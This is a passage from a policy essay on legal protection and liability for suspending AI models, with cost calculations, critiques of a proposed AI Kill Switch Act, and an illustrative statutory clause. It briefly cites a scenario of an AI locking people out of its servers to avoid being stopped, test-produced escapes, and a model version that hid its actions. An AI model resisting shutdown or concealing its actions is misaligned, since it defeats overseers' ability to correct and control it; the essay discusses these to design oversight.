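A safe harbour for good-faith stops can do harm by protecting too little or too much, as a small extension of the earlier cost model shows.

Suppose that suspending a model would cost its provider $1 million in lost revenue and its customers $20 million. If the model is dangerous, leaving it on would cost $500 million, of which the provider would bear a fifth, or $100 million. For society as a whole, suspension is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 21/500, or 4.2%. The provider's own threshold depends on the liability rule:

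| What the provider owes its customers | Its total cost of stopping | It stops when the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All their losses | $21 million | 21% |
| Nothing | $1 million | 1% |
| $3.2 million | $4.2 million | 4.2% |

A provider with no protection from liability waits far too long to stop, while one with full immunity stops too readily because customers bear nearly all the cost. The provider makes the right decision if it bears the same share of the cost of stopping as of the danger, which is a fifth in this example. No court could measure those shares accurately, but the example supports a modest, predictable payment over either extreme.

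It also shows why the law shouldn't treat a false alarm as proof of carelessness. If providers stopped at exactly 4.2%, stopping would be the right policy even though about 23 of every 24 stops would turn out to be unnecessary.

Full immunity would give operators less reason to keep a fallback. Making immunity depend on a tested fallback helps, but perhaps not enough. Reserve nurses for the large ambulance service would cost about £2.2 million a year. If an unprotected stop would cost the service £30 million in claims and penalties, the nurses are worth paying for only if the chance of a stop in any year exceeds 2.2/30, about 7%. A manager who thinks stops are rarer than that would save the money. The statute therefore also needs a direct duty to maintain the fallback.

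A provider might also use safety as a pretext for dropping an unprofitable customer or winning a price dispute. One useful test is whether it kept selling the same version to other customers who faced the same risk. If it did, there may be an innocent explanation, such as misuse by that customer alone, but the provider should have to give it. Refunding fees during the stop and limiting how long the protection lasts would make a pretext less profitable.

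A provider that can't tell whether it has met the conditions for protection will hesitate to shut down as if it had none. The conditions should therefore be steps the provider can check for itself, such as warning the operators on its list, reporting to the regulator and preserving the logs. Its protection shouldn't depend on whether thousands of operators have tested their fallbacks, because it can't control that. Each operator should be responsible for testing its own.

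### Who bears the customers' losses

Under most standard contracts, customers now bear nearly all the loss. That encourages them to prepare, but a customer such as an ambulance service can do little to make the model safer. Making the provider pay gives it a reason to build a better model but also, once there is a problem, a reason to leave the model on. A statute can separate these incentives by shielding providers from liability for the decision to stop, but not for the negligence that made stopping necessary. A provider that released a carelessly tested model would then remain liable for the harm the model did. Some providers would still be reluctant to suspend a model because doing so might expose their carelessness, though leaving it on would usually increase what they owe.

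The state is the obvious party to pay when officials order a stop without good reason. Knowing that a mistake will cost public money may make officials more careful, or too slow to act. A fund financed by a levy on providers would separate that cost from the officials' decision, but it would also make careful companies pay for careless ones unless the levy reflected each company's record.

### Could a kill switch cause the disaster?

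Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the AI Kill Switch Act would not solve its sponsors' problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They open with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A statutory switch would indeed be useless to those people if it were behind the same passwords. Bambauer and Nguyen would prefer the law to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

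Another opinion piece, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compares the switch to an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit the same access. The article concedes that a kill switch endangers availability rather than secrecy, as the chip did. But it argues that once banks, power grids and water systems depend on AI agents, a criminal or foreign state that gained control of the switch could disable many of them at once.

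Attackers have already targeted safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. Perez notes that they discovered it only because it shut the plant down by accident.

These are good reasons to protect a switch, but a weaker case against requiring one for hosted models, which providers can already shut down. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in under five hours without any kill-switch law. An attacker who took over a provider's controls could do the same today. A statute could make that harder by requiring regular tests of the controls and approval from two people for a general shutdown.

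The objection is much stronger for a model that runs on a customer's own machines, because a remote switch would give attackers a new way in. A statute could instead require a local switch under the operator's control. A fallback also limits the damage from a stop, whether an official, an engineer or a criminal caused it. A legislature could therefore adopt both a stop power and the resilience that Bambauer and Nguyen demand.

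The CyberScoop article also criticises the bill for excluding incidents during structured testing, even though tests produced the escapes that alarmed legislators. The criticism is fair, and a statute could cover a test from the moment the system reaches anything outside the test.

### Emergency powers and political misuse

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. If the law is vague, an official may do nothing for fear of exceeding the power, or may use it against a company the government dislikes. Public pressure could make such misuse more likely. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half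 wanted development to pause.

The June order shows how hard it can be to distinguish a safety decision from a political one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order's legal basis was plausible. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation, and it had used such letters to block chip sales to China. But it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law didn't cover it.

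The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Both facts would give a company in Anthropic's position reason to suspect that the order was political, but they don't prove it, since officials also had Amazon's report of a jailbreak.

Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued similarly that government should be able to block a model that outside assessment shows to be unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Defending the Kill Switch Act, Lieu argues more firmly that "emergencies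 are the wrong time to invent procedure." He says officials in June had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a global shutdown.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made the fullest case for emergency powers in a September 2025 report. It argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile". Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon summarises its proposals in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Under them, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the government would regularly rehearse its response with them. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that without such powers officials would be relying on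 old laws and "scrambling to find levers" during an emergency.

This argument and the fear of misuse lead to much the same drafting advice. Officials without a proper power will still act in a crisis, as they did in June, using whichever existing law fits best. A specific statute can at least require written reasons, limit the order's duration and send it to a court. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would also have required the minister to try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The American bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

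As a further safeguard, the statute could require the government to explain why comparable models don't need the same order. In June, that duty would have required it to address Anthropic's finding that eight other models could reproduce the exploit. These safeguards wouldn't completely restrain a determined government, because judges tend to defer to officials on national security and much of the evidence may be secret.

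### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration and comes from no bill. Its numbers are examples that a legislature would need to test.

> 1. **Service.** An operator must keep the essential functions of its service running at the minimum level its regulator sets, with or without any particular AI system. Every six months it must test its fallback with the live system switched off.
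> 2. **Stop.** A provider or operator may suspend an AI system if its duty manager reasonably believes that the system poses a serious danger. The regulator may order a suspension on the same ground, giving written reasons and the expected effect on essential services. An order lapses after 72 hours unless a court confirms it.
> 3. **Priority.** During a suspension, no contract or other law obliges anyone to supply or use the system. Paragraph 1 still applies.
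> 4. **Protection.** A provider owes its customers no damages for financial losses caused by a suspension if it warns operators of essential services beforehand (or, in an emergency, at the same time), reports to the regulator within 24 hours, and preserves the system and its records. This protection ends after 30 days unless the regulator extends it. Nobody may penalise an operator for reduced service if it passed its latest test and used its fallback. Both protections apply even if the alarm was false, but not if the suspension had a commercial or political motive.
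> 5. **Costs.** The provider must refund fees for the suspension period and pay operators of essential services their extra fallback costs, up to one month's fees. The state pays those fallback costs instead if the regulator ordered the suspension and the danger proves unfounded.
> 6. **Restart.** Nobody may restart the system until the provider has explained the alarm and corrected any fault, and an independent assessor has confirmed both. If an order lapses or a court cancels it, the provider may restart the system at once.

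Paragraph 4 covers only financial losses, so a patient could still sue a provider that caused an injury by stopping the model carelessly. The provider therefore has some reason to hesitate, but the warning it must give to qualify for paragraph 4's protection would also help to show that it had taken care.

### A justified stop and a false alarm

Suppose the ambulance service with 32 ambulances pays £6,000 a month for its model, or £200 a day. Working without it requires six extra nursing shifts a day at £300 each, or £1,800.

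At 7 p.m. on Friday, the provider's engineers report the mismatched logs and recommend a stop. The duty manager suspends the model at 7:20 and warns the operators on the emergency list at the same time. The nurses start ranking patients by hand, as they did in their last test. The provider preserves the model and its logs, and must report to the regulator by 7:20 p.m. on Saturday.

In the first case, investigators find that the engineers were right. The latest version hid some of its actions and ranked some patients wrongly. The provider removes the fault, an independent assessor confirms the repair, and the model returns after ten days. In the second case, the model had worked correctly, but the logs disagreed because the clocks on two servers had drifted apart. The provider corrects the clocks, the assessor confirms the explanation, and the model returns after three days.

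| | Justified stop, ten days | False alarm, three days |
|---|---|---|
| Extra nursing cost | £18,000 | £5,400 |
| Provider's payment towards it | £6,000 | £5,400 |
| Left for the ambulance service | £12,000 | £0 |
| Provider's refund of fees | £2,000 | £600 |

The ambulance service does better in the false alarm only because that shutdown was shorter. The clause applies the same formula to both cases, so the duty manager doesn't have to guess on Friday evening which case it is. If 300 of the provider's customers run essential services and pay similar fees, the provider owes them at most £1.8 million for their fallbacks, plus refunds. It can calculate that figure in advance and insure against it.

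If the suspension is justified, patients whom the model ranked wrongly can still sue the provider over the fault, because the protection covers only losses from the suspension. If the ambulance service had failed its last test, it would still receive the £6,000, but its regulator could penalise it for slow responses. The penalty would not help the people waiting that night. The clause would free the service from any legal duty to use the model, but the service would still not have enough nurses.

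If the regulator had ordered the stop, the state would pay the £5,400 after the false alarm. The order would lapse at 7:20 p.m. on Monday unless a court confirmed it. In the justified case, the regulator would have to take its evidence to a judge before then, possibly while the engineers were still looking for the cause.

A court could reach a different result if the clocks drifted again a month later and the provider suspended the model without checking them. It could find the provider's belief unreasonable and make the provider pay its customers' losses in full. It could do the same after the first alarm if the provider had switched the model off only for an emergency service that was refusing a price increase and left it on for the others.
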